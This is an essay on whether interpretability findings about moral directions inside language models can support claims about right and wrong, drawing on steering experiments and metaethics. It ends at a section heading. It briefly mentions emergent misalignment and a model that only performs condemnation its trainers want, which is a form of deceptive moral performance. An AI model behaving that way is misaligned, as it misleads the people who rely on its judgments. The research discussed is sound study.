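# Can finding moral concepts inside language models tell us anything normative?

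## The question, and what a reader needs to follow it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its builders do not write its rules by hand, so they cannot look up why it gives a particular answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by examining and altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. They have found patterns in these numbers that go with moral concepts such as harm, fairness and wrongdoing in general, and they can shift a model's moral verdicts by altering those patterns. A newer question is whether these findings bear on what really is right or wrong. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes philosophical work on AI and the nature of morality as still relatively underdeveloped.

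In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran 48 sentences about morally good acts and 48 about morally bad ones through several language models, including Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. In one good act the narrator smuggles clean water into a war-torn city on foot every night for a month, and in one bad act the narrator sets off a nuclear device in an ocean trench to cause a tsunami. The researchers recorded the numbers inside Qwen and subtracted the average for the bad acts from the average for the good acts. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, with good acts towards one end and bad acts towards the other. This direction also ordered scenarios that weren't used to build it, such as one in which a person pushes an amputee in front of a train because the amputee made them uncomfortable. When the researchers reversed the direction while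 the model was rating acts, the correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its ratings of things like the size of animals did not change.

The intervention changed the model, but it didn't make pushing an amputee under a train any less cruel. The harder question is whether we can learn anything about cruelty from the direction as it was before the intervention. That direction orders many acts roughly as people rank them. The ordering, or the way the model arrives at it, may give us reason to believe something about cruelty that we didn't already have reason to believe, or it may not.

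### Four things the finding could be about

Someone who reports a result like this might be making a claim about the model, the text it learned from, human moral thinking, or what is actually right or wrong, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim about the model is that this direction helps to produce its moral ratings. The intervention by Cho and colleagues supports that claim quite directly. Even for claims of this kind, though, researchers can choose a label that the evidence doesn't fully support. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models and found that the components used to judge theft are also used to judge rude remarks and risky shortcuts, so "moral" may be too narrow a name for them.

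A claim about the text would be that human writing contains some regularity that the model has picked up. Cho and colleagues suspect, for example, that people's use of the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike leads a model to represent them similarly. To establish this, a researcher would have to examine the text or compare models trained on different texts.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, to human moral thinking. It describes models as encoding moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment" (that is, with the same structure), and treats studying their internals as a way to examine how moral structure might arise through language. That inference depends on a link between what people write and what they think. The link may not be close, since people write a lot about murders and little about the promises they keep.

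The last kind of claim is about right and wrong, for example that cruelty is wrong, or that it is wrong for the same reason as theft. The dispute is about this claim. The others are empirical, and more experiments can settle them. The claims are easy to confuse because a single sentence can express them all. "The model has learned that cruelty is wrong" may mean only that the model gives cruel acts low ratings. But we normally say "learned that" only about things that are true, so a reader can think the experiment confirmed that cruelty is wrong.

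### How a language model learns from text

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which they feed the model enormous amounts of data to give it a broad base of information. A language model's task in this stage is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. When the prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

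At this stage, a model can develop a pattern that separates cruel acts from kind ones without anyone telling it which acts are wrong. The pattern can arise because tracking what people condemn helps the model predict the next line of a court report, an advice column or a novel. Human choices still affect what the model learns, since developers filter the data beforehand, partly to reduce harmful content.

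Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has had little training in answering questions helpfully. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and they have people compare its outputs so that they can reward the kind people prefer. Some also write principles of conduct and train the model towards answers that fit them. Post-training does a lot to shape a polished refusal to help with something cruel, but it may have less effect on how the model sorts acts in the first place, since Liga and colleagues found the same general mechanisms of evaluation in base models as in post-trained ones.

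So when a model rates an act as cruel, that rating can be traced to the people who wrote the training text, those who filtered it, and those who graded the model's answers or wrote the guidance. Both sides of the dispute accept this but disagree about how it affects the model's value as evidence.

### Reading and changing what is inside

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called an activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Similar passages tend to have activations near each other in this space.

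A direction is a line through this space along which some concept appears to vary. The subtraction that Cho and colleagues performed is a standard way to find one, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) lists it as a primary method. Here *v* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, and *h* is the activation of a new sentence. Multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results gives *h·v*, the sentence's position on the line. A sentence about a cruel act might come out at −3 and one about a kind act at +3.

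A probe is a simple classifier, often just a linear formula, that researchers train on a model's activations for labelled sentences to predict the labels of new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats whether the model uses that information as a separate, causal question.

To test whether a direction affects a model's output, researchers change the activation along that direction and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation, giving *h + av*, where *a* sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction, giving *h − (h·v)v*. This moves a sentence at −3 to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Cho and colleagues could not get reliable results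 from ablation, so they doubled the subtraction to *h − 2(h·v)v*, which moves −3 to +3. They are not certain why ablation fell short, but suggest that the model may hold moral information redundantly or strongly. Even after the reversal, the model's ratings still correlated with human ones at 0.68, so this direction does not account for all of the model's capacity to rate acts as people do.

Unlike the subtraction and the probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which sentences count as good. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few components from a large set. These components are called features. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is active and try to label it, perhaps as "descriptions of cruelty".

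Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a signal inside the model and for the thing in the world that the signal represents. A "cruelty feature" can therefore mean a list of numbers or cruelty itself, which is a property of certain acts. The *wrongness* of cruelty is distinct from both, since a model could represent cruelty very accurately and treat it as a good quality in a villain.

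### Ethics, metaethics and realism

First-order ethics is the study of what is right, wrong, good or bad. Its conclusions are normative claims, such as "breaking this promise is wrong". It has three main families of theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares using the case of helping someone in need. Consequentialists emphasize results, so they would say one should help because it will make people's lives go better. Deontologists emphasize duties and rules, such as treating others as one would wish to be treated. Virtue ethicists emphasize character, so they would say that helping is what a charitable or benevolent person does.

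Pushing the amputee under the train is wrong under all three theories. A model could sort flagrant cases like this one correctly while following any of the three, or none, so we can't use a direction built from such cases to tell which theory the model follows.

Metaethics asks what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. Moral realism is one family of answers. According to *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013), realists hold that people who judge cruelty to be wrong are claiming to report a fact, and that some such claims are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them, and "moral realism" here includes that addition. On this view, thinking cruelty acceptable would not make it acceptable. Its wrongness still depends on minds in another way, since it has to do with the victim's pain and the intentions of the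 person who inflicts it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) distinguishes realism's two main rivals by where they disagree with it. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think they all fail to, as claims about astrological forces do.

The disagreement over language models need not follow these metaethical lines. People with very different metaethics have reached the same first-order moral views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives the example of J. L. Mackie, who opened a book by attacking objective values and spent the rest of it defending a form of utilitarianism (the best-known kind of consequentialism). Similarly, a realist may think that models are useless as guides to the moral facts, and a non-cognitivist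 may welcome them as a way to make their attitudes more coherent.

### The two positions

The optimist begins with how moral philosophers already work. They test principles against judgments about cases and adjust each to the other until they cohere, a method known as reflective equilibrium that treats careful moral judgments as fallible evidence. A language model has been trained on far more of these judgments than any person could read, along with the arguments, excuses and regrets that surround them, and to predict new text it had to pick up much of what the cases have in common. Researchers can then check what its verdicts depend on, which is very hard to do with a person. If a verdict depends on something irrelevant, like clumsy grammar, that is a reason to discount it, and if one simple pattern lies behind thousands of verdicts, the principle that describes the pattern deserves consideration.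 People have already learned new ideas from programs that play games. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, cite work that extracted new concepts from chess and Go systems, and Lu recalls that professional Go players adopted moves first discovered by the program AlphaGo. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a moral and political philosopher, describes language models as "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind". If moral facts help to explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do, as some realists argue, then human writing carries traces of those facts and a model may have preserved some of them. The optimist can accept that a further premise is needed to get from measurements of a model to a moral conclusion, and holds that this premise can be as respectable as those on which ethics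 already relies.

The sceptic answers that people supplied the moral content before the model was involved. Cho and colleagues started with sentences already sorted into good and bad, and they checked the resulting direction against human ratings. Suppose researchers in a slaveholding society had done the same, with their own sorting, their own raters and a model trained on their own books. They could have obtained an equally clean direction that treated helping a slave to escape as theft, and it could have passed every test. The procedure can't show which direction is nearer the truth. Go is different, because a finished game has a winner, so a player who doubts a strange move can see whether it wins. Lu allows that some future AI might have an ethics of its own, but regards the ethics of present systems as ultimately a reflection of their makers' moral principles. On that view, anyone who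 cites the model in support of those principles is counting the same evidence twice. Some critics of moral realism go further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they argue that, given our upbringing and culture, we would have believed what we do whatever the moral facts were. If so, collecting more human beliefs doesn't improve the evidence. The sceptic doesn't have to accept that argument. A firm realist can be certain that cruelty is wrong, and hold that the reasons lie in what it does to its victims and that anyone could have found them without examining a model.

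## What it means to find a moral concept in a model

Cho and colleagues found their moral direction by subtracting one average from another, a method called difference-in-means. This method gives a direction for any two sets of sentences. The direction reflects whatever separates the sets on average, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. A toy model whose activations contain two numbers instead of thousands shows how this can go wrong.

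Suppose the first number rises with how good the act described in a sentence is, and the second with the sentence's length. (With a real model, nobody knows in advance what the numbers represent.) The good sentences average (3, 1) and the bad ones average (−1, 1). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives (4, 0), and dividing by 4 to scale it to length one gives the direction *v* = (1, 0). A new sentence's score is *h·v*, which here is just its first number. A sentence at (2, 5) scores 2, and would do so whatever its length.

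Now suppose the good deeds took more words to describe, so the good sentences average (3, 4) while the bad ones stay at (−1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction becomes (0.8, 0.6). A long, morally neutral sentence about a bus timetable, at (0, 5), now scores 0 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 3. A very short sentence about a rescue, at (3, 0), scores only 2.4, so the direction ranks the timetable above the rescue. Yet the direction appears to work on the sentences that produced it, where the good ones average 4.8 and the bad ones −0.2.

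The same mistake affects interventions. Ablating this direction from the timetable sentence subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6) and moves the sentence from (0, 5) to (−2.4, 3.2), which is lower on the goodness axis than the average bad sentence. If the model then judged the timetable to be bad, an experimenter would learn very little about how it handles morality.

Researchers can prevent this by matching the two sets for length, or catch it by testing the direction on sentences in which length and goodness vary independently. Length is easy to match because researchers can count words. Other things that tend to accompany wrongdoing in writing, such as blood, police officers and an angry narrator, are much harder to match.

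### Decoding, causal effect and selectivity

Evidence that a model contains a moral concept comes in three grades. The weakest is that researchers can decode the concept, meaning they can read it off the model's activations on new sentences. Stronger evidence is that altering the concept changes the model's outputs. The strongest is that the alteration is selective, leaving unrelated outputs unchanged.

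Early work mostly just decoded moral concepts from models. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) credits Schramowski and colleagues with discovering a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early language model, in 2021. The 2024 study used pairs of scenarios that online workers had ranked by pleasantness. One pair compared eating a sour apple with eating a capsule of laundry detergent. The researchers took the single line along which a model's activations varied most, and used the workers' rankings only to decide which end was the pleasant one and where to draw the cut-off. This method picked the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a version of BERT that other researchers had trained on the whole dataset.

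The result was surprising but modest. Eating detergent is unpleasant rather than wrong, so the result bears on morality only if morality is about pleasantness. Freire and colleagues also acknowledge that pleasantness was likely to be what varied most in the dataset, because its makers had designed it to isolate pleasantness.

Decoding also can't distinguish between concepts that apply to the same cases. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make this point about attempts to find a representation of truth. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be tracking what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe, since the labels would be nearly the same. Other researchers had already found that one such "truth" classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not". A probe for moral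 wrongness could similarly be tracking what is illegal, what most people condemn, or what is upsetting to read.

A causal effect shows that the model uses the information. It doesn't show that the intervention changed only the concept in question, because a strong enough intervention will disrupt almost anything a model does. When Cho and colleagues reversed their moral direction, the model's moral ratings moved away from people's, but that alone could have meant that they had broken the model.

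The model's steady ratings of animal sizes, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of weather rule this out. But none of these controls involves a kind of value, so a direction for goodness in general, covering good deeds, good prose and good watches, would also have passed the selectivity test. To show that a direction is specifically moral, researchers need controls that involve non-moral goodness or badness.

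### The value entanglement study

Cho and colleagues designed their study around such controls. They took 17 acts, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, producing 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. The least grammatical version of a kidney donation reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, both from −10 to +10, with 41 ratings per sentence. The raters distinguished morality from grammar. They gave that kidney donation sentence 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings across all 68 sentences was .05.

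Many models separated moral from grammatical judgments less well. The correlation between the two was .46 in Qwen2.5 7B, .39 in the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, .40 in Gemma 3 27B and .33 in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (.97) and were unaffected by grammar, but its grammar ratings depended on morality as well as grammar. For grammar, it gave −3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an equally faultless one about paying for clean water projects.

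Not every model showed the effect. Morality had almost no influence on the grammar ratings of two closed-weight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, or of the open-weight Qwen3 32B. A model's size did not predict how much morality affected its grammar ratings. Models from the same family tended to give similar results, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than size.

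A second set of 68 sentences placed objects at different prices in the background of the same 17 acts. For example, the kidney donor notices either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. Here the private models also erred, with correlations between economic and moral ratings of .46 for GPT-5.4 nano and .28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For Qwen2.5 7B that correlation was .73, while its economic ratings correlated with the actual prices at only .24.

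The price result is weaker evidence than the grammar result, because the researchers compared the models' ratings with retail prices and not with ratings from people doing the same task. The models had to rate whole sentences for economic value. If a person did the same for a sentence about a kidney donation and a watch, the donation might well affect their rating too.

The researchers then looked for the same confusion inside the models whose internals they could access. They built a grammar direction and a price direction in the same way as the moral one, and scored the sentences on each. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar scores reached .75 in one layer. A sentence's moral score again depended only on its morality, while its grammar score depended on both its grammar and its morality. The correlation between moral and price scores was .37 in an early layer but −.80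 in a middle one, where sentences about good deeds tended to score as cheap. Base models showed the overlap too, so post-training can't be its only source.

Finally, the researchers reversed the moral direction while the model was rating grammar and prices. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55. Moral information had apparently been distorting both sets of ratings. The improvement is a little puzzling, since reversing a bias should normally produce the opposite bias rather than remove it. Reversing the price direction did not change the price ratings, perhaps because they were already so poor.

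So the moral direction passes the test with animal sizes but fails it with prices. That failure matters if we want to draw ethical conclusions from the direction. Suppose a researcher finds that theft and cruelty both lie towards the bad end of one direction, and proposes that they are wrong for the same reason. If the same direction also lowers the model's estimate of a clock's value when someone sells fake cancer drugs beside it, then theft and cruelty may share nothing more specific inside the model than being bad in some way, which would hardly explain why either is wrong.

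A more charitable reading is that the direction may be specifically moral, since grammar and price didn't affect moral scores, but may have too much influence on other judgments. A teacher who marks down a well-written essay for its nasty opinions has a good concept of nastiness but is using it in the wrong place. The experiments don't show which reading is right, and the same question will arise in studies of narrower concepts, such as fairness or loyalty. Cho and colleagues suspect that the same overlap explains emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

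### Ethics features and the wording of the prompt

A moral concept would also be of limited use if the model used it only when a problem was worded in a certain way. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's ethics-related parts are prominent whenever it handles a moral problem, or whether the prompt's vocabulary determines which parts are prominent. They gave one small model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a platform that attaches an AI-written description to each of a model's neurons (its individual computing units). They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "fairness", "harm" or "guilt".

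About 5% of the listed neurons met this test, whatever the type of prompt, but their rank by strength of activation varied. The first ethics-related neuron was typically third on the list in trolley problems, where the model must decide whether to kill one person to save five, and ninth in the other prompts. Moral vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. The trolley prompts contain hardly any, whereas a request to rank five foundations of morality is full of it, and there the first ethics-related neuron came 78th. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people makes these neurons rank higher. They also report an exception, a question about America's role in world affairs, which has no identifiable victim but had an ethics-related neuron in second place.

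In 31 of the prompts, the researchers varied the trolley problem itself. Fifteen changed how one diverts the trolley, for example by pulling a lever, blocking a laser sensor, bribing a bystander or giving a military order. The other sixteen kept the lever and changed who was on the tracks. Varying the mechanism changed the eight most active neurons more than varying the people did, though the researchers ran no significance test. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases and against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

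From this they develop the hypothesis of "frame-conditioned moral computation", which is that the surface vocabulary of a prompt selects a family of features, such as medical or mechanical ones, and the model works out its answer within that frame. If this is right, researchers who find a direction using stories about theft may learn little from it about how the model handles a dilemma in a hospital.

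The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Dasdan and colleagues kept one response per prompt and had no non-moral prompts to compare with, so we can't say whether 5% is a lot. Relabelling a single neuron changes the ranking results. A neuron with a description about lasers may be prominent simply because the prompt contains the word "laser". Medical knowledge is part of judging a medical dilemma well, so its prominence needn't be a distraction from ethics. Most importantly, they didn't alter any neurons, and they list causal contribution as "Not measured here". Their study therefore leaves open whether ethics features have a special causal role. To find out, somebody would have to alter those features while rewording a problem without changing its moral content.

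### Behaviour and imitation

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside a model is not enough to identify a mental state, because we also need to see how the state shows up in behaviour across many situations. They discuss belief, desire and intention. For example, believing something differs from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a barrister might accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Both states guide action and are consistent with the person's other commitments, so to tell them apart we change the stakes or the evidence and see what happens. A barrister who only accepts that the client is innocent may still decline to hire them as a babysitter. A probe trained on a fixed list of sentences is too coarse to detect this difference.

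They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. We need to know that birds fly before we can work out what feathers contribute to flight.

The same argument applies to moral concepts. One model might represent cruelty as wrong, and another might represent it as something its trainers want it to condemn. On 96 ordinary sentences about good and bad deeds, the two models could look identical inside. To tell them apart, we would have to test them in situations where they might differ, such as a conversation where the user plainly admires cruelty and rewards the model for agreeing.

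This is a sound objection to relying on decoding alone. It has less force against an experiment like Cho and colleagues', which measured behaviour, namely the ratings the model gave. But rating one-line sentences is a very narrow kind of behaviour, and Friedman and Duede would want to see many more situations. They don't reject work on model internals, but they deny that it can provide most of the answer.

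Relying on behaviour is a problem because a good imitation behaves like the real thing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", where a model reproduces the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at mathematics.

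One way to test whether a model is only imitating moral judgment is to remove the cues an imitation would rely on. Published moral scenarios contain many such cues, because they use words like "steal" and "lie" and leave out irrelevant facts. In their 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues had six models and a group of lay people analyse 12 of these scenarios, and asked 590 judges which of two analyses was better. The models did as well as people or better on every measure. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without the loaded language and scattered the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the morally relevant facts. By the study's statistical estimates, a judge would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. Twelve scenarios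 is a small number, and the human answers were the best of several, but the drop is what we would expect if the models had been relying on the cues.

Irrelevant material can change verdicts too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) preceded moral questions with short passages about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. After an unpleasant passage, Llama 3.2 3B was 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right option in clear-cut cases. No model's drop exceeded 9 points when measured against a neutral passage, so most of the effect came from adding any text at all. Most of the models were very small, but in ambiguous cases even GPT-4.1 shifted by at least 10 points on average.

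Newer models look steadier when noise is added to a case. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added noise, including the passages that Shaw and colleagues had used, and compared the new lists with the old. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A tiny older model fell to about the level of unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect failure. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both of the Kilov studies, writes in the Cosmos Institute essay that sensitivity to moral features in short texts "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too easy.

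The newer study doesn't quite overturn the older one, though. It used cases selected for their high density of moral vocabulary, and the added noise diluted those cues but didn't remove them. It also doesn't contradict Shaw and colleagues, who measured verdicts, since a model could list the same considerations and still weigh them differently. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. The results make crude imitation a much less plausible account of the 2026 models, but they don't show what produces the lists. To find out, we need to look inside the models again and check whether a morally relevant fact changes the verdict through the features that represent it.

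### What a direction leaves out

Even a direction that passed all these tests would capture only part of a moral concept. Cho and colleagues treat value as a quantity, so a sentence's place on the moral direction gives only a degree of goodness. Telling a lie to save a friend and tying one's shoelaces might both score 0, the first because a lot of good and bad cancel out and the second because nothing is at stake. Anyone who understands morality knows that these are very different, and that only the liar may have something to apologise for.

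The rest of the concept, if the model has it, lies in how the network uses the direction. A unit in a later layer with weights *w* responds to an activation *h* roughly according to *w·h*, so moving the activation one step along *v* changes the response by about *w·v*. Suppose one unit makes talk of punishment more likely and has a *w·v* of −2, while another raises estimates of price and has a *w·v* of 0.5. A step towards the good end then makes the model less likely to talk about punishment and raises its estimate of the watch's price. The effect on punishment is part of anything we would recognise as a concept of goodness, while the effect on price is the sort of leak that the entanglement study found.

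Two models could rank every act identically and still differ in these connections. A low score might lead to blame, apology and repair in one model, but only to a change in tone in the other. To detect the difference, researchers would have to go beyond publishing the direction and trace what feeds into it and what it affects, across enough situations to tell a concept of wrongness from a habit of sounding disapproving.

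## From facts about models to claims about right and wrong

Suppose researchers trace everything that feeds into a model's direction for wrongness and everything the direction affects, and find that it matches our own concept in every respect. The sceptic argues that even this would not show that anything is wrong, because findings about models are descriptive, meaning that they are about how things are, and no normative claim follows from descriptive claims alone.

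The premise that the findings are descriptive is true if we word them carefully. Cho and colleagues found that the direction separates acts that people call good from acts that people call bad. If we report this as "the direction separates good acts from bad ones", it seems to follow that smuggling water into a war zone is good, because it falls at the good end. But the researchers had put the smuggling among the good acts before they ran the experiment, so that wording includes their verdict. Words like "bias" and "misalignment" need the same care, because we use them to report a fact and criticise it at once.

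### Hume's gap and Moore's question

The other premise goes back to *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". The change is easy to miss, but "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume thought these writers should explain how anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations.

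Just before this, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. We find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but we don't find its vice until we look into ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. Similarly, a researcher examining a model's activations can find numbers that correlate with disapproval, but nothing anyone could point to as the wrongness itself. Hume's view also creates a difficulty for the sceptic, because he thought that when we call an act vicious, we mean only that our nature makes us feel blame when we contemplate it. On that view, a good record of what people disapprove of is quite close to the subject matter of ethics.

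Defining "wrong" as "low on the moral direction" might close Hume's gap, since a measurement would then settle what is wrong, but G. E. Moore argued against all such definitions in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His argument is now called the open question argument. He considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire something amounts to asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thought anyone could see that the original question is different and much simpler. We also understand what it would be to doubt that the things we desire to desire are good, so he concluded that we must have two notions in mind.

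The argument works very well against defining "wrong" as a direction in a model's activations. We can agree that an act scores −3 on that direction and still wonder whether it is wrong, and people used the word "wrong" for centuries before anyone could measure a model's activations. If the definition were right, a developer could make an innocent act wrong by retraining the model.

The argument is weaker against more plausible definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports the objection that the argument's persuasiveness depends on the "paradox of analysis", a puzzle about how a correct definition could be informative. If a correct definition can surprise people who already use the word, a question may seem open to them even though the definition settles it. The argument also concerns only what words mean, so goodness could still be a natural property,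 just as water is H2O.

### Prior's counterexample

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior disproved the simple form of the premise that normative claims can't follow from factual ones. *Barriers to Entailment*, Charles Pigden's 2025 review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, presents the proof as a dilemma. The fact that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either-or" claim is true whenever one half of it is. If that "either-or" claim is true and tea-drinking is not common in England, it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

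If the "either-or" claim is normative, we deduced a normative claim from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, we used it and another non-normative claim to deduce that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, a normative conclusion follows from premises that aren't normative.

Nobody can discover a duty this way, so logicians have tried to restate the premise to allow for Prior's trick. Pigden's 1989 repair relies on the moral words in the first argument being idle, in the sense that we could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument would still be valid. Under his barrier, a moral term can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it is also in the premises or is idle in this way. The repair requires Pigden to deny that there is a genuine logic of "ought". Gerhard Schurz accepts such a logic, and proved a similar result about whatever falls within the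 scope of the "ought".

Russell takes a different approach in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, which considers all the ways the world could be and marks some of them as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if it can go from true to false when we change which worlds are ideal but keep all the facts fixed. Russell's barrier says that a normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises only if no such change could make the conclusion false while the premises are true.

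Suppose an argument's premises are true and some change of ideals makes its conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true through the change. The argument is therefore invalid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false.

We can use the same test on a finding about a model. Someone might find that cruel acts fall at the bad end of a direction in Qwen, and conclude that nobody ought to be cruel. If we keep every weight and activation in Qwen the same but let the ideal worlds include some that contain cruelty, the finding is still true but the conclusion is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the finding.

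Russell's barrier also handles Prior's arguments. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either-or" claim is true whichever worlds are ideal, so that argument falls under the "unless" clause. The argument for shooting New Zealanders has premises that are normative taken together, so the barrier doesn't apply to it. But Russell concedes a lot with the "unless" clause, because an argument with descriptive premises and a normative conclusion is valid exactly when the clause applies to it. Russell therefore gives us a way to find the valid arguments of this kind rather than ruling them out.

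Logic has other barriers like this one. *Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010) points out that we can't deduce claims about the future from claims about the past, or universal claims from particular ones, and that these barriers also face counterexamples like Prior's. Pigden notes that nobody concludes from this that claims about the future lack a truth value. Hume's barrier therefore doesn't support non-cognitivism or any other view on which moral claims don't state facts.

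The comparison with the future also shows that a barrier to deduction doesn't rule out evidence. We can't deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they are excellent evidence that it will. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that nonmoral facts can likewise be evidence for moral conclusions. We could measure how often a way of forming beliefs gets nonmoral matters right, or how often it leads to contradictions, and adjust our confidence in the moral beliefs it produces. This assumes that reliability on nonmoral matters carries over to moral ones, which is disputable, but the assumption is about evidence and is not itself a claim about right or wrong.

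### Bridge premises

So the sceptic is right that findings about models don't yield moral conclusions on their own. But they can still be relevant to those conclusions, just as a blood test is relevant to what a doctor ought to prescribe even though it doesn't entail a prescription. Both cases need a bridge premise, a normative or epistemic premise that connects the finding to the conclusion. The argument below has its bridge premise marked.

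1. Qwen2.5 7B gives lower grammar ratings to writing about bad deeds than to equally grammatical writing about good deeds.
2. A school uses Qwen2.5 7B to mark the grammar of its pupils' stories, and some of the pupils write about bad deeds.
3. (Bridge premise) It is unfair to lower a pupil's grammar mark because of what the characters do.
4. So the school is marking some of its pupils unfairly.

Cho and colleagues' evidence for line 1 comes from single sentences, so the school could reply that whole stories are different. We could check line 2 by asking the school. Line 3 is the only normative premise, and no measurement of Qwen is evidence for or against it. A head teacher who thinks schools should discourage nasty stories by every available means could accept all the study's numbers and still reject the conclusion.

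A writer can disguise the bridge as a conditional, such as "if the model marks like this, the school is being unfair." Conditionals of this kind are normative by Russell's test, even though they can sound like remarks about the model, and they are Prior's "either-or" claim in another form.

Some philosophers worry that once we add a bridge, the finding no longer matters. Selim Berker made this objection to arguments that use neuroscience to support consequentialism. In a passage that Sinhababu quotes, he says they either "rely on a shoddy inference" or appeal to normative intuitions that make the neuroscience irrelevant. In the school example, the finding does matter, because without line 1 nobody would know that there was any unfairness to correct. But the objection is right that we must already accept line 3 before we can conclude anything about fairness from the finding.

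Different bridges would let a finding about models bear on ethics in different ways:

- The model may be a reliable indicator, so that what it represents as wrong is likely to be wrong.
- A finding may undermine a moral belief by showing that the belief's causes have nothing to do with its truth.
- The structure of a model's concept may clarify what we ourselves mean by a moral word.
- A moral property may be identical to some natural property that the finding helps us to pick out.
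- A principle that we already accept may apply to the facts that the finding reports.
- The finding may show that someone can't do a thing, and if "ought" implies "can", they have no duty to do it.

### Applying a principle we already accept

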